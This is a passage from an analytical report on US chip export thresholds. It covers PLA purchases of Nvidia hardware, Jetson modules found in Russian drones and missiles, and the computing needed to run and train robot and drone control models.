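The total number of chips is also unknown. The public records exclude classified purchases, so they could greatly understate what the PLA has, but reissued tenders can make demand look larger than it is. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools over six months on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

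The largest contract in WireScreen's study shows how uncertain any estimate of chip purchases is. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) awarded the distributor Digital China 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers, or about $116,000 per server. That would cover eight H20s at $12,000 each but not eight H100s at $30,000 each. The servers could just as well contain Chinese chips, or mostly ordinary processors.

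Renting makes it even harder to count the chips the military uses, because it doesn't own them. The PLA's logistics force signed an agreement worth up to 20 million yuan with Paratera, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. One Chinese university pays 10 yuan an hour for an H800. At that price, 20 million yuan would buy 2 million chip-hours, nearly 14 times as many as DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1.

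### Two routes to military use

The PLA can benefit from American chips either by buying or renting them directly or by adopting models that civilian companies trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units most often sought American computing power through direct purchase. They also found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Adopting civilian models gives the PLA the benefit of far more chips than it could buy itself.

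Performance thresholds have little effect on direct purchases this small. One server of permitted chips can run DeepSeek's R1 model, and a unit that insists on restricted chips needs so few that a reseller can often find them. Whether a sale is legal depends mainly on the buyer. For example, an American company needs a licence to send anything to a university on the Entity List, and the US government normally refuses to grant one.

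The thresholds do matter for some resales within China. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, a company there can legally sell some Nvidia products to a blacklisted university if they come from outside the United States, fall below certain technical limits and do not contain too many controlled components. The article found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's partner list had won bids from blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022. Nvidia says that companies on the list do not necessarily receive its products.

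Thresholds affect the second route more, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and the speed of each one largely determines the cost. The Wire China cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that more than nine in ten of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. If slower chips delay the next generation of Chinese models, they also delay the PLA's use of those models.

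DeepSeek shows how a gap in the thresholds can later benefit the military. The 2022 limits allowed the H800, DeepSeek used it to train V3 and then R1, and PLA units now ask for servers to run R1. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had also given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026: *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). This help concerned the use of the H800, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

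BIS has since closed that gap, but anyone, including a PLA unit, can now download R1, and new limits on chips cannot prevent that.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military has no need for its chips. In 2025 the company told Business Insider that China had "more than enough" domestic chips for military purposes, and that buying "a handful of older products" to test the American competition was not a security concern. It also said that restricted chips would be useless to a military without support, software and maintenance. Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA could not rely on American chips because of the security risk.

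After WireScreen published its figures, a spokesman called it silly to think that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." He told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more.

That comparison is misleading for most of the tasks in the records. Companies use 100,000 chips to train leading models or to serve millions of people, but a PLA unit needs only eight to run R1 for a small staff. Units that download a finished model would probably buy chips in small quantities.

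Nvidia's claim about domestic chips has more support. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the companies with the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips, according to Cheung and Lau. A Reuters review in October 2025 also found that organisations linked to the PLA wanted and used Huawei chips. Two Huawei servers with a total of sixteen Ascend 910B chips, at 64 GB each, have 1,024 GB of memory and could hold R1, which fits on one H20 server.

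In August 2025, the Chinese government warned firms against using Nvidia's H20 chips, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

McFaul and Bresnick accept that many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology and that they cannot assess how many American chips the PLA uses. They argue that PLA units still ask for American chips, including for work with military applications. These requests show that some units prefer Nvidia's products or find them easier to use, but they don't show that the units need them.

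The stronger objection to Nvidia's claim that China has enough chips "for all of its military applications" is that the claim leaves out the chips needed to train the civilian models those applications use. The PLA may have enough Huawei chips to run DeepSeek's models, but Chinese companies do not have enough to match American developers in training new ones. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which he puts at less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce.

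## Nvidia Jetson computers in Russian drones

Recognising objects in a camera image takes far less computing power than running DeepSeek-R1. Since June 2025, Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, an edge-computing module that costs a few hundred dollars, in four types of Russian weapon. One is the Molniya drone, which killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, apparently while its own software was choosing the final target. The Orin's performance is far below the US export-control thresholds for advanced AI chips. Other US rules forbid its sale to Russia, but Russia has obtained it anyway.

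According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, both armies already use machine vision on a large scale, but only in the last stage of an attack, when software locks onto a target that an operator has picked. In newer systems, the software also picks the target. A Jetson could do either job, so finding one in a weapon does not show which it did.

### Two finds in June 2025

On 9 June 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine described a new Russian strike drone, the V2U, which Russian forces were using on the front near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that the agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets on its own. The agency also published photographs of the drone's parts, including a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin.

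Reports differ on the model of the Chinese part. Hubina identifies it as the Leetop A203, as does the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and TechSpot name the A603, another Leetop board. Hubina quotes the agency directly, so the agency probably wrote A203. The difference matters mainly for tracing the seller.

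Ukrainian forces shot down another drone with an Orin near Sumy the same month, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. It was an upgraded Geran-2 (Russia's name for the Iranian-designed Shahed-136) with the number MS001. Defence Intelligence took it apart and counted 97 foreign components, 65 of them American. According to Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, Defence Intelligence was more cautious about this drone than about the V2U. It believed that the Jetson allowed the drone to recognise targets and steer itself in the final approach, but it had not confirmed that the drone used AI to avoid air defences.

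The MS001 also had an encoder that turns the camera's picture into high-definition video, possibly for transmission during flight. If so, a person may have been watching and choosing targets. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, described the drone as a "digital predator" that needed no outside commands. The agency's published findings do not support a claim that strong.

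### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile that Russian aircraft launch from up to 300 kilometres away. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* interprets the markings as an Orin NX's, with 8 or 16 GB of memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the chip as the 16 GB version. Tom's Hardware says the MS001 contained an Orin NX too, but the agency's own database entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), lists an Orin Nano Developer Kit, a slower and cheaper computer that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists.

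The reports also differ on what the date in the markings, March 2025, refers to. Tom's Hardware takes it as the month a factory packaged the chip, while Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* take it as the month the whole module was made. If the date is only the chip's, it doesn't show when someone mounted the chip on the module. On either reading, the part reached Russia about three years or more after the United States had cut off such exports, so it cannot have come from pre-war stocks.

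Sources disagree about which weapon contained a Chinese Honpho camera. Tom's Hardware suggests that it was in the missile, where the Orin processed its images. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) likewise attributes all 35 newly listed components to the missile. Levytska, who relays the agency's list, attributes the components to several weapons and places the camera in the jet-powered Shahed-4 drone. If she is right, the Orin is the only published evidence that the missile recognises images.

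### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 24 August 2026, The New York Times published the most detailed account of an Orin in combat. It interviewed Ukrainian officers, drone experts and members of the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones that it makes in large numbers, over Zaporizhzhia since May. On 6 July, about six of them flew towards a filling station in the city. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

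The Ukrainian experts offered several kinds of evidence that no human was controlling the drone, which Meduza sets out in detail:

- **Radio silence.** The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and air defence crews detected no signals from the group. This is good evidence that nobody was steering. But a drone that simply flies to fixed coordinates would be just as silent.
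- **Terrain images.** The module was not encrypted, and investigators found pictures of the ground that the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. These concern navigation and not the choice of a target.
- **Target categories.** The investigators also read the drone's code and said that it showed which kinds of object, such as propane tanks, the software had learned to recognise and attack. This is the only direct evidence that the software chose targets.

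Outsiders have been able to verify only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones of the same type, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The only public account of the code comes from Ukrainian investigators, whose government publishes such findings partly to strengthen efforts to cut off Russia's supplies. Still, Ukraine had found similar drones, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before 6 July. Autonomous targeting is the most likely explanation, but it has not been proven.

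Russian operators sent the drones to that filling station, and the software only chose what to hit there. The phrase "fully autonomous", which appeared in many headlines, refers to that final choice.

According to Tom's Hardware, the drone hit the wall of an apartment block before reaching the target it had selected, and exploded close to people who had taken cover underneath. This was a flight error, and nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook people for propane tanks. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the building, but would still have been attacking a filling station in a city.

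Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said the country tested a system in 2026 that selects its own targets, using it against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests.

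### The Orin's place under the thresholds

Nvidia advertises the Orin NX at up to 157 trillion 8-bit operations a second. As usual in its brochures, that is twice the dense speed, which the US rules count:

157 ÷ 2 ≈ 78.5 trillion dense operations a second

TPP = 78.5 × 8 ≈ 630

That is 13% of the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres, and well under 1,600, where the data-centre limits begin. About 25 of these modules would match the rated speed of one H100.

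The Orin Nano kit listed for the MS001 is even slower. Nvidia rates it at 67 trillion operations a second on the same generous basis, which gives a TPP of about 270, or 6% of the limit.

### Why recognising objects takes so little computing

An object detector needs far fewer parameters than a language model because it only has to tell a short list of things apart, while a language model has to deal with almost any subject. The detector also applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, so it can do a lot with few parameters. A small detector of the kind that counts cars in traffic footage has about 3 million parameters, while a fairly small language model has 8 billion.

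Such a detector performs around 9 billion operations on each image. For 30 images a second, the calculation is:

9 × 10^9 × 30 = 2.7 × 10^11 operations a second

This is about 0.3% of the Orin NX's dense speed. Real programs reach only part of a chip's rated speed, but even if the module ran at a tenth of it, the detector would use less than 4% of that reduced speed. At one byte per parameter, the detector takes up 3 megabytes of memory, and the module has at least 8 gigabytes.

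Training the detector also takes little compute, and a single gaming card is enough. With a standard public collection of about 118,000 photographs, it takes roughly 10^18 operations, a quarter of the estimate above for one pass through ChatBIT's data.

Recognising objects reliably from a moving aircraft is harder, because the weather, the angle and the light all change. Better training pictures help more with this than a faster chip. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and they have also placed plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to try to confuse the software.

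### The rules that do apply

Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send Russia any item on the Commerce Control List, and BIS normally refuses it. That includes the Orin, which falls under the list's lighter entry for slower chips. The rule also applies to foreign companies that resell American products, and to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Tom's Hardware writes that the United States does not control hardware that can run AI models locally, which is roughly true of sales to most countries, but not of sales to Russia.

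A further rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item will go to the armed forces, or to a company that makes weapons, in Russia, China and a few other countries. For Russia the rule covers nearly everything under US export law, whatever its performance, while for China it covers a list of items that includes slower chips. An American distributor can therefore sell an Orin to a Chinese maker of farm drones without a licence, but needs one to sell it knowingly to the PLA. The United States and its allies have also agreed on a list of about 50 categories of goods, many of them electronic, that Russia most needs for its weapons, and they ask companies to take special care with these.

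The law already forbids sending an Orin to a Russian drone factory. Lower performance thresholds would not change that, but they could restrict sales to the countries through which the modules pass.

### How the modules still reach Russia

All of these rules depend on someone in the supply chain knowing, or admitting, where the module will end up. Nvidia sells Jetsons through distributors to schools, hobbyists and makers of robots and cameras in many countries. Tom's Hardware estimates that hundreds of thousands or even millions of Orin NX modules are sold each year, and found one listed at a German shop for €685. Buyers can resell a module without telling Nvidia, and other firms, such as Leetop, build it into their own products.

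Smugglers have relabelled Nvidia products as consumer gadgets and forwarded them in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey, TechSpot reports. It cites US investigators' estimate that $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia by such routes in 2023. The estimate covers all Nvidia products, but Jetsons sell for $249 to about $800 each, so a tenth of that sum would buy between 2,000 and 7,000 of them.

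About 60% of the foreign parts found in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to Ukrainian figures cited by The Insider. Central Asia is another route. UNN relays a report that IDS, a Russian company under Ukrainian sanctions, bought Nvidia products through an intermediary in Uzbekistan.

The Jetson is one of many commercial products to reach Russian weapons in this way. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study with the investigators of Conflict Armament Research, covers such components in the Kh-69 missile and Shahed-type drones. Defence Intelligence thinks Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own. Russia loses a computer with every one-way drone, so it needs a steady supply, which stricter enforcement could at least make more expensive and less reliable. A higher price could matter for a drone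 as cheap as the Molniya, though it would hardly matter for a cruise missile.

Operators currently guide the Lancet, a widely used Russian strike drone. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia is trying to give it autonomous targeting with Jetson-based modules, according to the Kyiv Post.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells the Orin as a consumer-grade product to students, developers and start-ups for "a wide range of beneficial applications". It said that the modules are not available in Russia and that it did not design them for military purposes. It added that many resellers sell used modules and that it cannot track products after selling them. Nvidia promised to act if it found any customer violating US export controls.

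Most of Nvidia's response is fair. The company closed its Russian offices and ended direct sales in 2022, as OODA Loop notes, and none of the published findings shows that it sold a module to Russia or knew of such a sale. Its remark about used modules is less convincing. The Orin in the missile could have been second-hand, since 17 months passed between the date on its chip and the Ukrainian announcement, but it could just as well have come new from a distributor.

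Nvidia has a tool that verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 of its data-centre chips, and in November 2026 the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A similar check would be much harder for Jetsons, because they are cheap, widely scattered and often never connected to the internet.

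The day after the Times published its article, IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, wanted Jensen Huang to testify about how Nvidia monitors the use of its products. Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December. According to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*, he said the supply chain was so complex that it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up. He was explaining how restricted chips had reached China, but tracking a module that costs a few hundred dollars is even harder.

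US officials are also considering tighter export rules for Jetson products, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), which does not identify the officials. As of 30 November, they had not decided which models to cover, if any.

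## Robots: on-board computers and the training of control models

A humanoid robot needs a faster computer than a drone that only recognises objects, because it has to keep its balance, interpret instructions and work out how to move its arms and hands. Chips below the US thresholds can do all this on board. Developers can also use them to train a robot to walk in minutes and to fine-tune an existing control model for a new task within hours or days. The most capable robot models come from companies with very large clusters, and most of these models run in data centres.

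### Jetson Thor under the thresholds

Nvidia released Jetson Thor, its fastest robot computer, in August 2025. The developer kit cost $3,499, according to Nvidia (2025). The advertised speed of 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second is twice the dense speed on which TPP is based. Pathak (2025), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*, gives the dense speeds at three precisions:

- 4-bit: 1,035 × 4 = 4,140
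- 8-bit: 517 × 8 = 4,136
- 16-bit: 258 × 16 = 4,128

The highest result counts, so Thor's TPP is 4,140, or 86% of the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres. The module has 1.75 times the TPP of the H20 and draws at most 130 watts. Its weakness is memory bandwidth, which is 273 GB a second, about a fifteenth of the H20's.

Jetson Thor has a close relative, a car computer built around the Thor chip, which Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* lists under 4A994.L. That entry covers computers that contain chips from the lighter category, 3A991.p. For Jetson products, *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, refers customers to distributors. *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*, from the distributor Arrow, puts the kit under 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products with encryption. If such a product also reached the AI thresholds, it would fall under 5A992.z, which CustomsMobile's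 copy of the rules lists among the controlled AI items.

The two codes differ, but both place Thor outside the restricted group, as the TPP calculation does. Arrow's version of the kit is for a group of regions that includes China. A notice from another seller, Waveshare (*Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*), says Nvidia forbids sales to Russia, Iran, several other places and anyone on the Entity List. China as a whole is not among the places named, though the notice rules out military use everywhere.

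### What a robot computer has to run

Many robots divide control between two programs. A small, fast controller keeps the robot upright by setting the position of every joint 50 times a second or more. It may have only a few hundred thousand parameters, so almost any chip can run it. A larger program decides what the hands and arms should do. In recent robots, the larger program is often a vision-language-action model, which combines image recognition, language processing and control of movement (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*).

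The American company Physical Intelligence released one such model, π0, in February 2025 for anyone to download. About 3 billion of its parameters process the camera images and the instruction. Another 300 million produce the movements, starting from random ones and refining them in ten steps. The model outputs 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

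At two bytes per parameter, Thor has to read the large part (6 GB) once and the small part (0.6 GB) ten times:

(6 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 273 ≈ 0.044 seconds

Three camera images and an instruction come to about 800 tokens, which take roughly 4.8 × 10^12 operations to process. At 40% of Thor's 16-bit speed, that adds 0.047 seconds. Thor can therefore plan a second of movement in about a tenth of a second. The Orin NX would need around half a second, which leaves little time to react if something slips.

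Memory bandwidth matters so much for these models that a module with far less computing speed can do nearly the same job. In July 2026 Nvidia announced the T3000, a smaller Thor with 32 GB of memory and an advertised speed of 865 trillion 4-bit operations a second. If that figure is twice the dense speed, as is usual, its TPP is 1,730. But it has the same bandwidth as the full Thor, 273 GB a second, and Nvidia says it runs language and robot models about as fast, according to Robotics 24/7's *NVIDIA adds new Jetson Thor computers to advance mainstream robotics* (2026). The US officials considering tighter rules for Jetsons would have to set a very low TPP limit to make much difference to robots.

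Thor is less suited to large language models. Its 128 GB of memory can hold a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, but the module can read the whole model only about four times a second, compared with 57 times for an H20.

### Chinese humanoids and their computers

Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a bank estimate that Baptista reports for Reuters. Two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, accounted for around three-quarters of the 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*.

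Both companies use Jetson Thor. Nvidia named only Western adopters in its English launch statement, but its Chinese announcement also listed Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot, UBTech and EngineAI. In June 2026 Nvidia and Unitree presented a humanoid for research laboratories, built from Unitree's H2 robot and Jetson Thor. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) lists Stanford University among the intended customers.

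Cheaper robots have less powerful on-board computers. The basic version of Unitree's small G1 humanoid has an ordinary processor, and the version for researchers adds a Jetson Orin.

Some Chinese chips have rated speeds similar to Thor's. D-Robotics, a company that grew out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, offers a robot computer rated at 560 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with Thor's 517 trillion. The carmaker XPeng puts three of its own Turing chips in its IRON humanoid and gives their combined speed as 2,250 trillion operations a second. These ratings don't measure how fast a chip runs a particular model, and companies may count operations differently. Still, losing access to Thor would probably delay Chinese robot makers rather than stop them.

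Their dependence on Nvidia's software may be harder to end. AgiBot built Genie Sim 3.0, its platform for training and testing robots, on Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator, according to LeBigData's *Agibot lance Genie Sim 3.0*. A company that replaces the computer in its robots also has to adapt and retest the programs it wrote for Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's partnership with Unitree drew criticism in China over this dependence and over possible data leaks to the United States, according to OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026). The United States has similar worries and has banned imports of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs, though its rules let Nvidia sell computers to Chinese robot makers.

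### Robot dogs and humanoids for the PLA

In April 2025 the Chinese military asked for a 33-pound (15 kg) robot dog with an Nvidia Jetson module. Neowin describes the request as part of a pilot project, while CryptoRank says it was for a training programme. The military later withdrew the request. Neither report says which Jetson the military specified, but even an Orin NX would be enough to recognise objects and steer a four-legged robot.

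The rule on military buyers would have applied to that sale if an American exporter knew where the module was going. But the PLA can also buy robots that already contain a computer. Unitree sells its cheapest robot dogs for less than $3,000 and has taken a position against military uses. However, Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that Unitree had sold its technology to universities that supply equipment to PLA units.

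Before its 2025 request for robot dogs, the PLA had issued a tender in November 2024 for ones that would scout in packs, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025).

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. Baptista examined more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents, and found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. The PLA did issue a tender for one humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 it set aside roughly $300,000 for a system that collects and labels sensor recordings for humanoids. The state arms maker Norinco has a humanoid called Fuxi that a person can control remotely, so the robot doesn't have to make every decision itself.

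Humanoids still use a lot of energy and often fail outside controlled demonstrations. A faster chip would not solve either problem. The data-collection system suggests that the PLA also considers training data a bottleneck.

### Learning to move in simulation

Most walking robots now learn to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The method resembles the one DeepSeek used for R1, except that each attempt is a series of movements instead of a written answer. A graphics card simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. At each step, a small neural network receives the state of each copy and controls its joints. The program rewards a copy for moving at the requested speed and penalises it for falling or jerking. After a few dozen steps, it adjusts the network to make the better movements more likely.

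No simulation matches reality exactly, so engineers vary the friction, the robot's weight and other conditions across copies of the simulation. A network that works in all of these versions has a good chance of working on the real robot.

Researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia showed in 2021 how little hardware this takes. They trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes and stairs in about 20, with a single workstation graphics card. The longer run used 4,096 simulated robots, with 24 steps of a fiftieth of a second between updates and 1,500 updates in all:

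4,096 × 24 × 1,500 × 0.02 seconds ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days of walking

The trained network then controlled a real ANYmal. Its roughly 300,000 parameters are about a ten-thousandth as many as π0 has.

Humanoids are harder to balance, but they no longer take more time to train. In December 2025, Younggyo Seo and colleagues reported training walking controllers for two humanoids, including Unitree's G1, in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090. The slightly slower RTX 4090 D would take perhaps 17 minutes.

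In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel presented Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained its network in simulation for 50 minutes on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. In flight, the network ran on an older Jetson, the TX2. The researchers also had to record real flights to correct errors in the simulation, and Swift learned to fly only one track.

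In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It had a single camera and carried a Jetson Orin NX, the model that Tom's Hardware identified in Russia's S-71M missile.

For this kind of training, a gaming card can be better than a data-centre chip. Physics simulators mostly use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at which the RTX 4090 D reaches about 74 trillion operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100 and 44 trillion for the H20. Simulators that also produce realistic camera images benefit from gaming cards' circuits for tracing rays of light. The H100 lacks these circuits and, according to Nvidia's documentation, Isaac Sim does not support it. The thresholds therefore restrict the H100 but permit the RTX 4090 D, which is better suited to this training.

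Some control models take much more computing to train. In November 2025, Nvidia researchers described SONIC, a controller that lets a humanoid robot copy a wide range of human movements. Training it on 700 hours of recorded motion took about 9,000 chip-hours. Eight chips of the same speed would need about 47 days, which is slow but feasible for a small laboratory.

### Teaching a control model new tasks

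Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation than walking, because cloth, cables and the grip of fingers are difficult to simulate accurately, so developers rely heavily on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns to reproduce the movements, as a robotics specialist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A vision-language-action model trained on data from many robots and tasks needs fewer new examples than one trained from scratch.

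Pretraining such a model takes a cluster, but fine-tuning it takes one machine or even one card. Four models released since the beginning of 2025 show the difference:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Physical Intelligence, 2025) | 3.3 billion | About 10,000 hours of robot data | 22.5 GB of memory with LoRA, 70 GB for all parameters |
| GR00T N1 (Nvidia, 2025) | 2.2 billion | About 50,000 H100-hours, on up to 1,024 chips | One 48 GB workstation card |
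| SmolVLA (Hugging Face, 2025) | 0.45 billion | About 30,000 chip-hours for the whole project | About four hours on one A100 |
| Cosmos Policy (Nvidia and Stanford, 2026) | 2 billion | Begins with a finished video model | About 48 hours on eight H100s |

The memory figures for π0 are minimums. Fine-tuning π0 with low-rank adapters just fits on an RTX 4090 D, which has 24 GB of memory. Updating every parameter requires a larger chip, but one H20 is enough. The Cosmos Policy training run, which taught a two-armed robot four tasks from 185 demonstrations, would take about 13 days on eight H20s running at the same percentage of their peak speed.

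A company with permitted chips could even repeat the pretraining of GR00T N1, which took less than 2% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. Running at the same percentage of peak speed as the original chips, 256 H20s could do it in about 54 days. Data is the greater obstacle, because someone has to record robot demonstrations one by one or generate them in a simulator, whereas text for language models is available on the internet.

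These figures leave out the computing used to train the models that robot developers start from. π0 and GR00T N1 both contain a vision-language model pretrained on images and text. Cosmos Policy starts from one of Nvidia's Cosmos video models, which predict how a scene will change. Nvidia reported using 10,000 H100s over three months for the first generation of Cosmos models. If the chips ran throughout, that is about eight times the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3.

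A Chinese team can start from a Chinese model instead of an American one. In January 2026 Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its vision-language-action model Spirit v1.5, which then led a benchmark of 30 tasks on real robots. It succeeded in 50.33% of attempts, more than Physical Intelligence's π0.5, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). That success rate is too low for the model to be of much use in a factory, so buyers would still have to fine-tune it for their own tasks.

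### Robot models from large clusters

Google DeepMind came much closer to factory standards with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it announced on 10 November 2026. On working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets from boxes of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The robot's maker, Apptronik, said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of additional training.

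This pilot covered one kind of task, and a 4% failure rate can still stop a production line. A DeepMind director said that closing the gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. But the trial shows how a developer can use a leading general model to improve a robot model. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's largest language models, to generate thousands of simulated scenes from real camera images, which helped the robot model handle new tasks and conditions.

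Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to Google's partners and runs on cloud servers, so each command reaches the robot with a delay. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes On-Device 2, a smaller DeepMind model that runs locally without a connection and can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of data.

General language models can now control robots as well, though they handle objects badly. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine models write programs to control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts. It played a toy piano and found its way around a warehouse without trouble. But none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together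 they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 trials.

A separate controller kept the simulated robot balanced throughout. Anthropic's tests also found that leading models could not control humanoids without an already trained movement controller. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined the results of an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, on another benchmark and found that specialised robot models remain better at precise handling. Astra still came top overall because it did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number.

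GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, and it pauses for seconds to think about its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Such a model is also expensive to use. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to direct robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, and each attempt initially cost $164 in AI processing. Better control software cut the cost to about $13 and the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, without any change to the model.

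Permitted chips cannot train such a model at reasonable cost. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. A B200, a standard Blackwell chip, has about 15 times the H20's 16-bit speed. If OpenAI used B200s, matching them would take about 1.5 million H20s, more than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered in early 2025.

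A Chinese robot maker without access to these models could still divide the work in the same way. A server of H20s in the factory could run a large open-weight model that plans each job, while a Jetson on the robot runs the faster programs that carry it out. The robot would react quickly enough, but it would plan only as well as the best open-weight model available.

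## The US rules of 2026: the H200 and rented computing power

In 2026 the US government twice changed its rules for chips above the thresholds. In January it became willing to license Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, and in November it began to limit how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies. The limit applies to the combined computing power of many chips, not to each chip. It rules out the largest training runs but allows more than enough computing power for fine-tuning.

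### Licences for the H200

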